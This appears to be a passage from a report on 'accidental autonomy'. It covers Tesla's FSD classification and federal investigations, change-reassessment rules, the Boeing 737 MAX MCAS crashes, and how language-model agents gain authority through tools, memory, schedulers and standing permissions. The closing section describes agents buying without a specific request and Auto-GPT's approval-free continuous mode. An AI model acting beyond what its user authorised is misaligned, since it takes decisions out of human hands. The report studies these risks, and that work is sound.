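| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | Need not supervise, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions and brings the car to safety if something fails | Nothing, while the system is driving |
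| 5 | Does the same wherever a typical driver could drive | Nothing |

A car at Level 2 and a car at Level 4 may both steer themselves across a city, but the maker of the Level 2 car intends someone to be watching. SAE describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured", because no complete set of tests could identify a system's level. An update that makes a Level 2 system drive ten times as far between errors therefore leaves it at Level 2, unless the maker also stops intending someone to watch.

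That is defensible in a document that defines terms, and SAE states that the document imposes no requirements. Legislators and regulators have nevertheless based rules on it. According to *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), a post on a blog about autonomous vehicle safety, companies use a "Level 2 loophole" to test autonomous vehicles on public roads without the oversight that applies to higher levels.

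#### The argument over Tesla's design intent

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions on city streets. Tesla first released the software as a "beta" to selected customers and now sells it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla classifies it as Level 2. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, disputed that classification in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021).

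SAE's automation levels depend on design intent, which has been used to argue that Tesla's system was Level 4. Tesla's own description stated that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which matches the definition of Level 4. Tesla's customers were supervising the car, but under SAE's rules supervision does not lower the level. A Level 4 feature on a test vehicle remains Level 4 even though a test driver has to watch it. On this reading, the customers Tesla called beta testers were test drivers of a Level 4 system, and California required a permit that Tesla did not appear to have.

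Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles in letters that its development path would "firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability", and that the final public release would be Level 2. Widen and Koopman found no unambiguous statement in the letters that the Full Self-Driving beta was Level 2. They also noted that the letters described current capabilities, whereas SAE's levels depend on intent. They added that if Tesla denied intending to build a Level 3 or 4 system, its marketing of "Full Self-Driving" was misleading.

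The argument is good but not conclusive. Tesla's description also said that unsupervised use lay in the future and depended on proven reliability and regulatory approval. A company can sincerely intend to sell a supervised product now and an unsupervised one later, using much of the same code. A commentary from Stanford CIS (2021), a law school centre, takes roughly this position, describing FSD as functionally a driver assistance system and "aspirationally" an automated one. The underlying disagreement is over whether a product that changes every few weeks should be judged by the intention for its current version or for the whole programme. SAE's phrase "production design intent" implies that design ends before production begins, but the design of a car that receives continual updates may never be finished.

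Widen and Koopman (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust*, later proposed that the law distinguish test platforms from production vehicles instead of relying on SAE's levels. This would at least focus on something a regulator can check, such as whether a company is still collecting evidence that its software works.

#### The driver remains responsible

*Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that Tesla responds to critics by saying it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), likewise wrote when it opened an investigation of FSD in October 2025 that the driver of a Level 2 system "remains fully responsible at all times".

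However, being responsible for a decision is different from making it. FSD enters a junction unless the driver stops it, so the driver monitors the decision rather than making it. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) examines whether some driving inputs within FSD's "control authority" prevent the driver from supervising when the car performs them unexpectedly. In some of the reported incidents, the car seemed to move into an opposing lane with little warning, and in others it stopped at a red light and then drove on.

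Courts have not always held the driver solely responsible. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its older and simpler assistance system, and a federal judge upheld the verdict of about $243 million in February 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was asked whether drivers could text while using FSD and said they could, depending on the surrounding traffic. A remark like that may reduce drivers' supervision of the system more than a software update would.

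Tesla plainly meant FSD to choose its own lane changes, so calling it unplanned autonomy needs qualification. It is unclear whether anyone assessed it as a system that makes such decisions alone. A Level 2 safety argument depends on controllability, a person's assumed ability to prevent harm when the system goes wrong. If a new version makes a mistake too suddenly for a driver to react, the argument no longer covers it, even though the label, the manual and the driver's duties have not changed.

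### The investigations of Tesla in late 2026

Two federal investigations concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. One, on traffic violations, covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles and began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. By December 2025, the agency had received 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports.

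The other investigation concerns poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it developed a system to detect when glare, dust or fog was impairing the cameras, and sent it to existing cars as an update. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor conditions or gave no alert until just before impact. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

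The visibility case also shows how hard it is to track a system that changes by update. Tesla began work on a better detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. Tesla may also have under-reported crashes because of limits in its data and labelling, so the true number could be higher than nine.

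Updates can also reduce a system's authority. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. The remedy, an over-the-air update, made alerts more prominent, added checks and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, after finding crashes in cars that already had the update. Digital Trends points out that such a recall can have a high completion rate even if the software doesn't work, because the rate counts only the cars that received it.

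In a later crash, on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed this. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three further fatal crashes from partly redacted federal records. A system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it, and crash counts alone do not show whether FSD is more dangerous than an unassisted driver.

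Tesla now also runs robotaxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) opened a review of a petition about them in October. The document refers to a Model Y with an "Automated Driving System" engaged. The same agency treats a Model Y sold to a customer with FSD (Supervised) as having driver assistance. The difference may be entirely justified, but it again depends on what the maker has said the feature is for.

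### When a change requires a new assessment

In the United States, carmakers certify their own compliance with safety standards, and NHTSA generally acts after a defect has appeared. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December 2025, the agency demands a list of every relevant software change since production began, with the reason for each and Tesla's assessment of its effect on safety, as well as any changes due in the next 120 days. Other rules require some of this work before a change takes effect. These rules differ mainly in what they compare a new version with.

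A made-up rule shows why the comparison matters. Suppose a company must reassess its email assistant whenever an update raises the refund limit by more than 10%, and the supplier raises it by 9% in each of ten updates. Compared with the version just before it, no update crosses the threshold, although a limit of $100 has become:

$100 × 1.09¹⁰ ≈ $237

Compared with the last version that anyone assessed, the second update already crosses it, because 1.09² is about 1.19.

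The following four rules come from different fields. Aircraft certification has its own rules for changed designs, which became important for the 737 MAX.

| Rule | What triggers a new assessment | Who judges | Could many small changes stay below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "substantial modification" | A change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose of a high-risk system | The provider at first, with regulators able to challenge it | Possibly, since the definition has no express rule for adding changes together |
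| UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software updates | An update that affects the characteristics for which an authority approved the vehicle type | The carmaker, through a process that the authority has certified; the authority decides on any new approval | Less easily, since the carmaker must compare functions with those of the approved vehicle |
| US guidance on pre-approved changes to medical devices | A significant change outside the plan that the regulator authorised | The manufacturer at first; the regulator authorises the plan | Not if the manufacturer follows the guidance, which requires it to consider accumulated changes |
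| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | For testing, any change after initial operational testing; for senior review, a substantial difference from the approved weapon | Military testers and, for the review, senior officials | Hardly for testing, but possibly for the senior review |

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The Act leaves cars largely to vehicle-approval law.

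Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the same company usually decides whether a change is substantial and whether the changed system passes. Another business that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary one a high-risk purpose, legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

Much depends on how the provider words the system's "intended purpose". If the provider of a recruitment tool describes it as "ranking candidates for review", an update that automatically rejects the lowest-ranked tenth ought to count as a change of purpose. If the description is "managing applications", the provider could argue that the purpose hasn't changed. It would still have to consider whether the update affects compliance, since the Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. An email assistant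 would probably fall outside the high-risk category, so its supplier could add automatic sending without considering either question.

#### UN Regulation 156

Regulation 156 applies in the European Union, Japan and other places that have adopted it, but not in the United States. It requires carmakers to have a certified system for managing updates, which an authority reviews at least every three years. For each update, the carmaker must record whether the update affects any approved system, and whether it adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or switched off when the authority approved the vehicle. If the approval would no longer cover the updated car, the carmaker must go back to the authority before releasing the update.

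The comparison with the approved vehicle makes it harder for a system's authority to grow gradually, and the word "enables" covers functions that are inactive in the car until an update turns them on. A carmaker that followed this procedure would also have the change history that NHTSA had to request from Tesla by letter. The regulation is less helpful when an update keeps a function's name and approved limits but makes it operate less cautiously within them, for example by changing lanes in gaps that the previous version would not have used. The carmaker has to recognise this as an alteration, but may see it only as better performance.

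#### Medical devices

American manufacturers ordinarily need new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. For software that uses AI, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks, including the combined effect of the changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

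Under such a plan, a regulator gives a manufacturer standing permission to make certain changes. The plan works to the extent that its limits are specific. It might allow a program that flags suspicious scans to be retrained for new scanners, as long as the program still finds at least 95% of tumours in a fixed set of test images. It should not allow the program to start clearing scans that no radiologist will read, because changes must stay within the device's intended use.

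For changes outside a plan, the FDA's guidance on software deals with their accumulation better than the other rules do. The manufacturer should compare each new version with the device that the FDA last cleared, rather than with the previous release, and consider the combined effect of all the changes since then. But the guidance is not binding, and the manufacturer makes the comparison itself. If it concludes that no submission is necessary, it keeps its reasoning on file, and the FDA may never see it unless an inspector asks.

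#### Weapons

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition depends on what the weapon can do. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are "designed" to function autonomously, so the exemption depends on the designers' intent. A weapon that accidentally gained the ability to select its own targets would meet the definition, but its developers would have no reason to request a review.

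The directive's testing rules are more useful against accidents. After initial operational testing, any change requires new tests to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. Those tests must also identify new operating states and changes in the state transition matrix, a table of the conditions a system can be in and the moves it can make between them. Of all the directive's rules, this one comes closest to checking for a missing human decision. In such a table for the email assistant, a message could previously get from "drafted" to "sent" only through "approved by the employee". The schedule adds a direct move from "drafted" to "sent", which a tester could see without reading the code or knowing what the supplier intended.

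## The Boeing 737 MAX flight-control function

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that prompted the term "accidental autonomy" killed 346 people. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software in the flight control computer that could push the aircraft's nose down without an instruction from the pilots. Like the systems in the previous section, MCAS gained authority in stages, but Boeing made these changes before the aircraft entered passenger service.

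### What MCAS sensed and moved

The MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s. Early in the design, Boeing found that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up further when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Without a correction, the MAX might not have met American rules on how an airliner must handle, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, set up this review with NASA and nine foreign authorities.

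MCAS made the correction by changing the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, though its purpose was to change how heavy the control column felt. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the column, which moves hinged panels called elevators at the back of the stabiliser. To avoid pushing or pulling the column constantly, they also "trim" the aircraft, using switches to change the angle of the whole stabiliser.

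The US National Transportation Safety Board describes how the delivered version worked in NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

1. MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed.
2. It then moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. When the measured angle fell below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabiliser to its earlier position.
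4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after they used the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used one at a time and did not compare them. If that sensor gave a false high reading, lowering the nose did not correct the reading, so MCAS never reversed its nose-down trim. The pilots then had to trim the nose up themselves, but doing so also reset MCAS, allowing it to activate again.

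The pilots were also slower than MCAS. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees, while their electric trim moved it at 0.2 degrees per second with the flaps up:

MCAS: 2.5 / 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds

Pilots: 2.5 / 0.2 = 12.5 seconds

### The extension to low speed

Boeing already had a function called MCAS on a military tanker based on its 767. The first version for the MAX was intended for wind-up turns, high-speed turns that get progressively tighter. To activate, it required a high angle of attack and a high g-force, the force that presses people into their seats in such a turn.

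During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS. An aircraft can stall in slow, level flight without any unusual g-force, so Boeing dropped the g-force requirement. That requirement had also provided some protection against a bad sensor. In gentle flight, a false angle-of-attack reading could not have activated the first version, because the g-force would have been too low.

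The low-speed version also raised the maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, much more than the original safety assessment specified, according to the Indonesian accident report as quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). The 2.5-degree limit applied only at low speed, because Boeing had added low-speed values to the table that MCAS used and kept the high-speed ones. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also mentions 0.6 degrees, but that figure comes from a separate test of three seconds of ordinary trim at 0.2 degrees per second.

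The safety work did not keep pace with these changes.

| Version of MCAS | What it did | Safety work on record | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision C | Acted at high speed | Hazard assessment, system safety assessment and failure analysis | The full cockpit effects of one faulty angle-of-attack sensor |
| Revision D, early 2016 | Also acted at low speed, with a larger movement and no g-force condition | A new hazard rating by pilots in a simulator | An updated system safety assessment and failure analysis |
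| Revision E, certified in March 2017 | Flew on the delivered aircraft | None | The same two updates |

The official accounts differ on Boeing's simulator tests and hazard analysis. NTSB investigators report that pilots reassessed the hazards after the March 2016 change and kept the same rating, and they describe simulator tests up to MCAS's maximum authority. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. According to AirlineRatings, Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing had tested neither the full 2.5 degrees at low speed nor repeated activation. These accounts could all be correct if the maximum was still 0.6 degrees when Boeing ran the tests, and if the pilots' later reassessment produced a rating but no written analysis.

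Boeing did not update the safety assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. The same stabiliser movement does have more effect at high speed, but the low-speed version of the function could also act minutes after take-off, when an aircraft has little height to lose.

### The hazard rating and the four-second assumption

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" on a four-level severity scale. A major failure may increase the pilots' workload or make the aircraft harder to control. According to the Indonesian report, a higher rating would have required a more rigorous analysis, which could have exposed the flaws in the design (Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019)).

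Outside the normal range of flight conditions, Boeing did rate a failure as hazardous, which allowed a probability of no more than one in ten million. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the probability that MCAS would fail by the probability that the aircraft would be in those conditions, which it took to be one in a thousand. MCAS itself then needed a failure probability of only one in ten thousand:

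10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for calculating reliability.

The rating of "major" depended on the pilots. Boeing assumed that they would take one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react, and that by then the stabiliser would have moved only a little:

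0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

The original limit of 0.6 degrees would have stopped MCAS after about 2.2 seconds at the same rate, before the pilots were assumed to react. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, MCAS could keep moving the stabiliser for five seconds after the assumed reaction time if nobody intervened. The larger limit therefore made the pilots' response essential to safety, and Boeing kept its assumption about how quickly they would respond.

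Little evidence supported the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. The figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The three-second part of it dates to the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported it. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even when they expected them.

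The simulator tests were also much easier to handle than a real failure. Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column become heavier, but they did not get the other alarms that a false angle-of-attack reading sets off. Boeing also concluded that several activations would be no worse than one, reasoning that the crew would fully restore the trim after each.

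The pilots who were supposed to respond knew nothing about MCAS. A draft of their operating manual had described it, but Boeing removed the description in early 2016, around the time of Revision D. No formal process ensured that experts in safety, training and human factors agreed to the removal. As a result, the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of MCAS.

### Lion Air flight 610

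On 28 October 2018, before the first accident, engineers in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air MAX involved. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error, according to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT.

MCAS activated repeatedly on the next flight, to Jakarta. The captain eventually noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew finished the flight with the manual trim wheel. After landing, they reported some faults but not the stall warning or their use of the cutout switches. The aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack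 sensors, which would have directed maintenance staff to the cause.

A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. The times below are local.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:20:35 | As the nose wheel lifts, the captain's control column starts to shake, warning of a stall. It shakes for most of the flight. |
| 06:20:44 | The first officer reports that the two airspeed readings disagree. |
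| 06:21:12 | He reports that the altitude readings disagree too. |
| 06:21:52 | He asks air traffic control for somewhere to hold and reports a "flight control problem". |
| 06:22:33 | The flaps are fully up. MCAS trims the nose down for about 10 seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units. |
| 06:22:44 | The pilots trim the nose up for 5 seconds, to 4.7 units. |
| About 06:32 | The aircraft disappears from radar and crashes into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. |

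MCAS's first activation moved the stabiliser by 2.3 degrees and the pilots reversed 0.9, so the stabiliser was still 1.4 degrees further nose-down than before. After a second activation, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly towards the end.

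KNKT investigators attributed the crew's difficulties to multiple alerts, repeated MCAS activations and frequent conversations with air traffic control. They also criticised the design and certification of MCAS, the aircraft's maintenance and the crew's performance. The pilots on the flight from Denpasar survived the failure without knowing what MCAS was, but they found the remedy only after several activations, whereas Boeing had assumed it would take pilots four seconds.

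### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add information about the effects of false angle-of-attack readings to the flight manual. If the stabiliser moved by itself, pilots were to set the cutout switches to "cutout" and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, another MAX took off from Addis Ababa. Shortly afterwards, its left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one's. The captain's column began to shake, and his airspeed and altitude readings dropped below the first officer's.

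After the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain partly reversed the movement. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. He fully reversed this second movement but not the rest of the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the new instructions required.

The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim while the aircraft was still out of trim. The pilots could then trim only with the manual wheel, which takes more force to turn the faster the aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim. They had to keep pulling on their columns to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the electric trim. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the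 nose down again. The aircraft crashed at 08:44 local time, killing all 157 people on board (Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, *Preliminary Report*, 2019).

In their final report of December 2022, the Ethiopian investigators gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a false angle of attack, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. American investigators disputed several findings and complained that the report paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB (2023)). They had already published their comments on the draft because the Ethiopian bureau had left those comments out of the final report (NTSB (2022)).

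### Why certification missed the sensor

On 8 March 2017 the FAA amended the 737's existing certificate to cover the MAX, the plane's 12th derivative, so Boeing did not have to certify it as a new aircraft (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020)). The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967. Under its Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to show that the parts it changes, and any parts affected by those changes, meet current requirements, with some exceptions, but it does not have to reassess the rest of the aircraft.

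The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside this review because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect how they worked. But MCAS used their readings, so a sensor fault that had previously produced false warnings and instrument readings could now also move the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the rule also cover "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensors.

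The review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. It concluded that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how systems and people work together. The FAA's guidance on when a changed aircraft needs a new certificate focused on large structural changes. Neither new software nor a changed role for the crew counted as "substantial". An update could therefore take a decision away from the pilots without being classed as a major change.

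The FAA asked Boeing about cumulative effects when it considered pilot training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for assessing them and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016, shortly before Boeing extended MCAS.

MCAS received less attention than other changes for two further reasons. Boeing's engineers did not regard it as "new or novel", partly because the military tanker already had a version. Boeing also did not identify it as subject to the rule that crews must be able to use equipment safely, so nobody designed tests of how pilots would respond to it.

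The FAA had also delegated much of the certification to a unit of about 1,500 people within Boeing. The FAA office overseeing this unit had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliner programmes. The FAA initially kept responsibility for MCAS safety documents but later passed it to Boeing. The documents the FAA received described MCAS in fragments, and some did not mention that it had been extended to low speeds. The review's members believed that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

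The US House committee's majority staff were harsher. They blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, a "lack of transparency" by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020)). This is compatible with the review's finding that both organisations followed the rule on changed aircraft, because a company can comply with that rule while relying on poor assumptions and telling the regulator too little.

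### Changes to MCAS and to the law

The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the MAX for return to service. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS activates only if both sensors agree and acts only once in response to a false angle of attack. Pilots can also always override its maximum movement with the control column. Boeing said that it was also updating manuals and training.

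After the accidents, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Where a design relies on pilots responding immediately, the NTSB wanted manufacturers to consider every alarm the pilots might face at the same time. It also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about how pilots respond, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers of large airliners must now give the FAA details of any system that operates a safety-critical function or changes the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. They must describe how the system can fail and report design changes that materially alter this information. They must also disclose any handling problem that would make the aircraft fail to meet the rules if software did not correct it. The FAA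 may not delegate certain findings on critical design features until it has examined the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. The Act also directed the FAA to work with foreign authorities on reforming the certification of changed aircraft.

The disclosure rule applies to a system because of what it does, whether or not its designers call it autonomous. Every version of MCAS would have qualified, and Boeing would have had to report the larger movement, but the FAA would still have had to recognise why that change mattered. The rule is also less useful when nobody realises that a system can act by itself.

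### Was MCAS autonomous?

John McDermid argues from MCAS's behaviour that it was in effect autonomous, and the path test supports his argument. A path ran from the sensor through the computer to the stabiliser without a human decision along it. Pilots could respond to a movement with the trim and cutout switches, but MCAS did not need their approval to begin one. It took control of the stabiliser during what the pilots reasonably regarded as manual flight.

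The main objection is that MCAS was a simple control law. It compared a measurement with a threshold and ran a motor, which requires no more judgement than a thermostat does. It extended the 737's existing speed trim function, which already adjusted the stabiliser automatically. On this view, the accidents happened because an automatic system relied on one sensor, and the remedy is to compare two sensors.

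MCAS failed on these two flights because it relied on a single sensor. The aircraft's sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other, so even a crude comparison of their readings would have prevented both accidents. Boeing's hazard rating allowed a design without a backup because Boeing assumed that the pilots would quickly correct a failure. McDermid considers how people take control back from a machine to be the central problem in the case. He applies the ethical principle that "ought implies can", so if pilots ought to override MCAS, its designers must ensure that they can. A second sensor alone would not give pilots the knowledge and time that he considers necessary.

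Faulkner and Nicholson add that accidental autonomy emerges when "differences in models compete over resources and control". This describes the Lion Air flight well, because MCAS and the pilots took turns moving the same stabiliser. MCAS acted on a false angle of attack, while the pilots tried to keep the aircraft climbing. The conflict resembles those between phone features that share an actuator, except that one side was a human crew that did not know MCAS existed.

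The term "unplanned autonomy" does not fully fit MCAS, though, because Boeing deliberately designed it to move the stabiliser without asking the pilots. Its engineers also listed unintended activation as a hazard. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reached its main recommendations without describing MCAS as autonomous, so engineers can correct these errors without the term. Using it might even have misled them into looking for sophisticated decision-making in a system that had none.

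MCAS was probably partly planned and partly unplanned. The high-speed version was an ordinary automatic function with a small, assessed authority. The version that crashed two aircraft could act in slow flight, move the stabiliser about four times as far and do so repeatedly, based on one sensor. Boeing chose each of these properties, but the records contain no safety analysis of the combination. The extent of MCAS's authority was unplanned, and only the pilots limited it.

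How Boeing and the FAA classified MCAS's purpose may have mattered more than whether anyone called it autonomous. Boeing presented it as a handling aid, but the review's members could not rule out that it worked as stall protection. Under FAA guidance, a system that identifies stalls is not acceptable if a single failure can trigger it by mistake. If Boeing and the FAA had put MCAS in that category, they would have had to address its reliance on a single sensor before the MAX entered service.

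Boeing's redesign follows both interpretations. MCAS now compares the sensors, which corrects the weakness in the control law. Limiting it to a single activation and restricting how far it can move the stabiliser reduce its authority and let the pilots regain control. MCAS still moves the stabiliser without a pilot's approval, but its autonomy is now planned because regulators have assessed it as a system that does so.

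## How language models become agents through tools and permissions

Boeing's engineers connected MCAS to a motor from the start, whereas a language model by itself only takes in text and returns text. The model produces its text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). People turn it into an agent by adding parts, often one at a time and from different suppliers, so it can be hard to say who decided that it should act alone.

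### Adding the parts one at a time

Suppose a baker asks a language model to help order flour. The model writes a sensible order, but the baker still has to log in to the supplier's website, copy the order into the form and submit it.

**Tools** let the model act, though it still only writes text. When it writes a request in an agreed format, such as the name of the order form and a number of sacks, a surrounding program, called a wrapper or harness, carries out the request. The wrapper also determines whether anyone can approve the order first, so a model that is harmless in one product can spend money without approval in another.

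**A loop** feeds the result of each action back to the model and prompts it for the next step. If the supplier is out of stock, the model can look for another mill. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, explains that agents use the same models as chatbots but run them in a loop. One request can now lead to dozens of actions, and the baker will not know in advance what they are.

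**Memory** is a set of notes that the wrapper saves and shows to the model in later sessions, so the agent no longer has to ask which flour the baker prefers. But each question was also a chance to notice a mistake, and a note from March about doubling the order for a weekend market may still affect orders in November.

**Stored credentials** let the agent log in without waiting for a person to type a password. That wait works as an approval step, even though password prompts aren't designed for that purpose. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can use stored passwords without the model seeing them, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). This protects the password from leaking but does not limit what the agent does once it has logged in.

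**A scheduler** starts the agent at five every morning, whether or not the baker is awake. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the news agency Anadolu that agents keep working while their users shower or sleep, which he regards as their defining feature.

**A standing permission** removes the approval box. For the first few weeks, the wrapper shows the baker each order and waits for approval. The orders are good, so the baker eventually clicks "always allow".

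| Parts so far | What the system can do | What the baker still does for each order |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | Write an order | Asks, logs in and places the order |
| + tools | Fill in and submit the form | Asks, logs in and approves |
| + loop | React to results and try alternatives | Asks, logs in and approves |
| + memory | Reuse earlier facts and instructions | Asks, logs in and approves, but answers fewer questions |
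| + stored credentials | Enter the supplier's site | Asks and approves |
| + scheduler | Start by itself | Approves |
| + standing permission | Order flour | Nothing |

In this sequence, the standing permission removes the last human decision. Before that, the agent could check the stock at dawn, compare prices and fill in the form, but it could not place the order without the baker.

People do not always add the parts in this order. If the baker had clicked "always allow" while still starting each session by hand, adding the scheduler later would have removed the last decision about buying only when the baker's requests specified a purchase. An agent with permission to buy may respond to "see whether we need flour" by buying, even though that request, unlike "buy ten sacks from the usual mill," does not specify a purchase. Some tools have no approval box, so the decision point disappears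 as soon as the baker connects the tool.

A standing permission matters more the longer it lasts. Suppose the baker would have refused one order in 200, and that mistakes on different days are independent. Over 300 unattended mornings, the chance of at least one such order is:

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

The baker's experience before granting the permission is weak evidence about this risk, because three weeks of daily orders would include no bad order about 90% of the time.

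### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

Programmers began to publish popular wrappers in spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of them, BabyAGI, had the model write a list of tasks, work through it and revise it, but the original script had no tools for acting on anything else. Auto-GPT could also search the web and write files. By default it showed the user each command and waited for approval, but users could approve a batch of commands in advance or switch on a "continuous" mode that ran without approval. Users have therefore been able to grant standing permissions since the first popular wrappers. The models of that time often got stuck or repeated themselves, so commands run without individual approval usually wasted the user's money and did little to anyone else.

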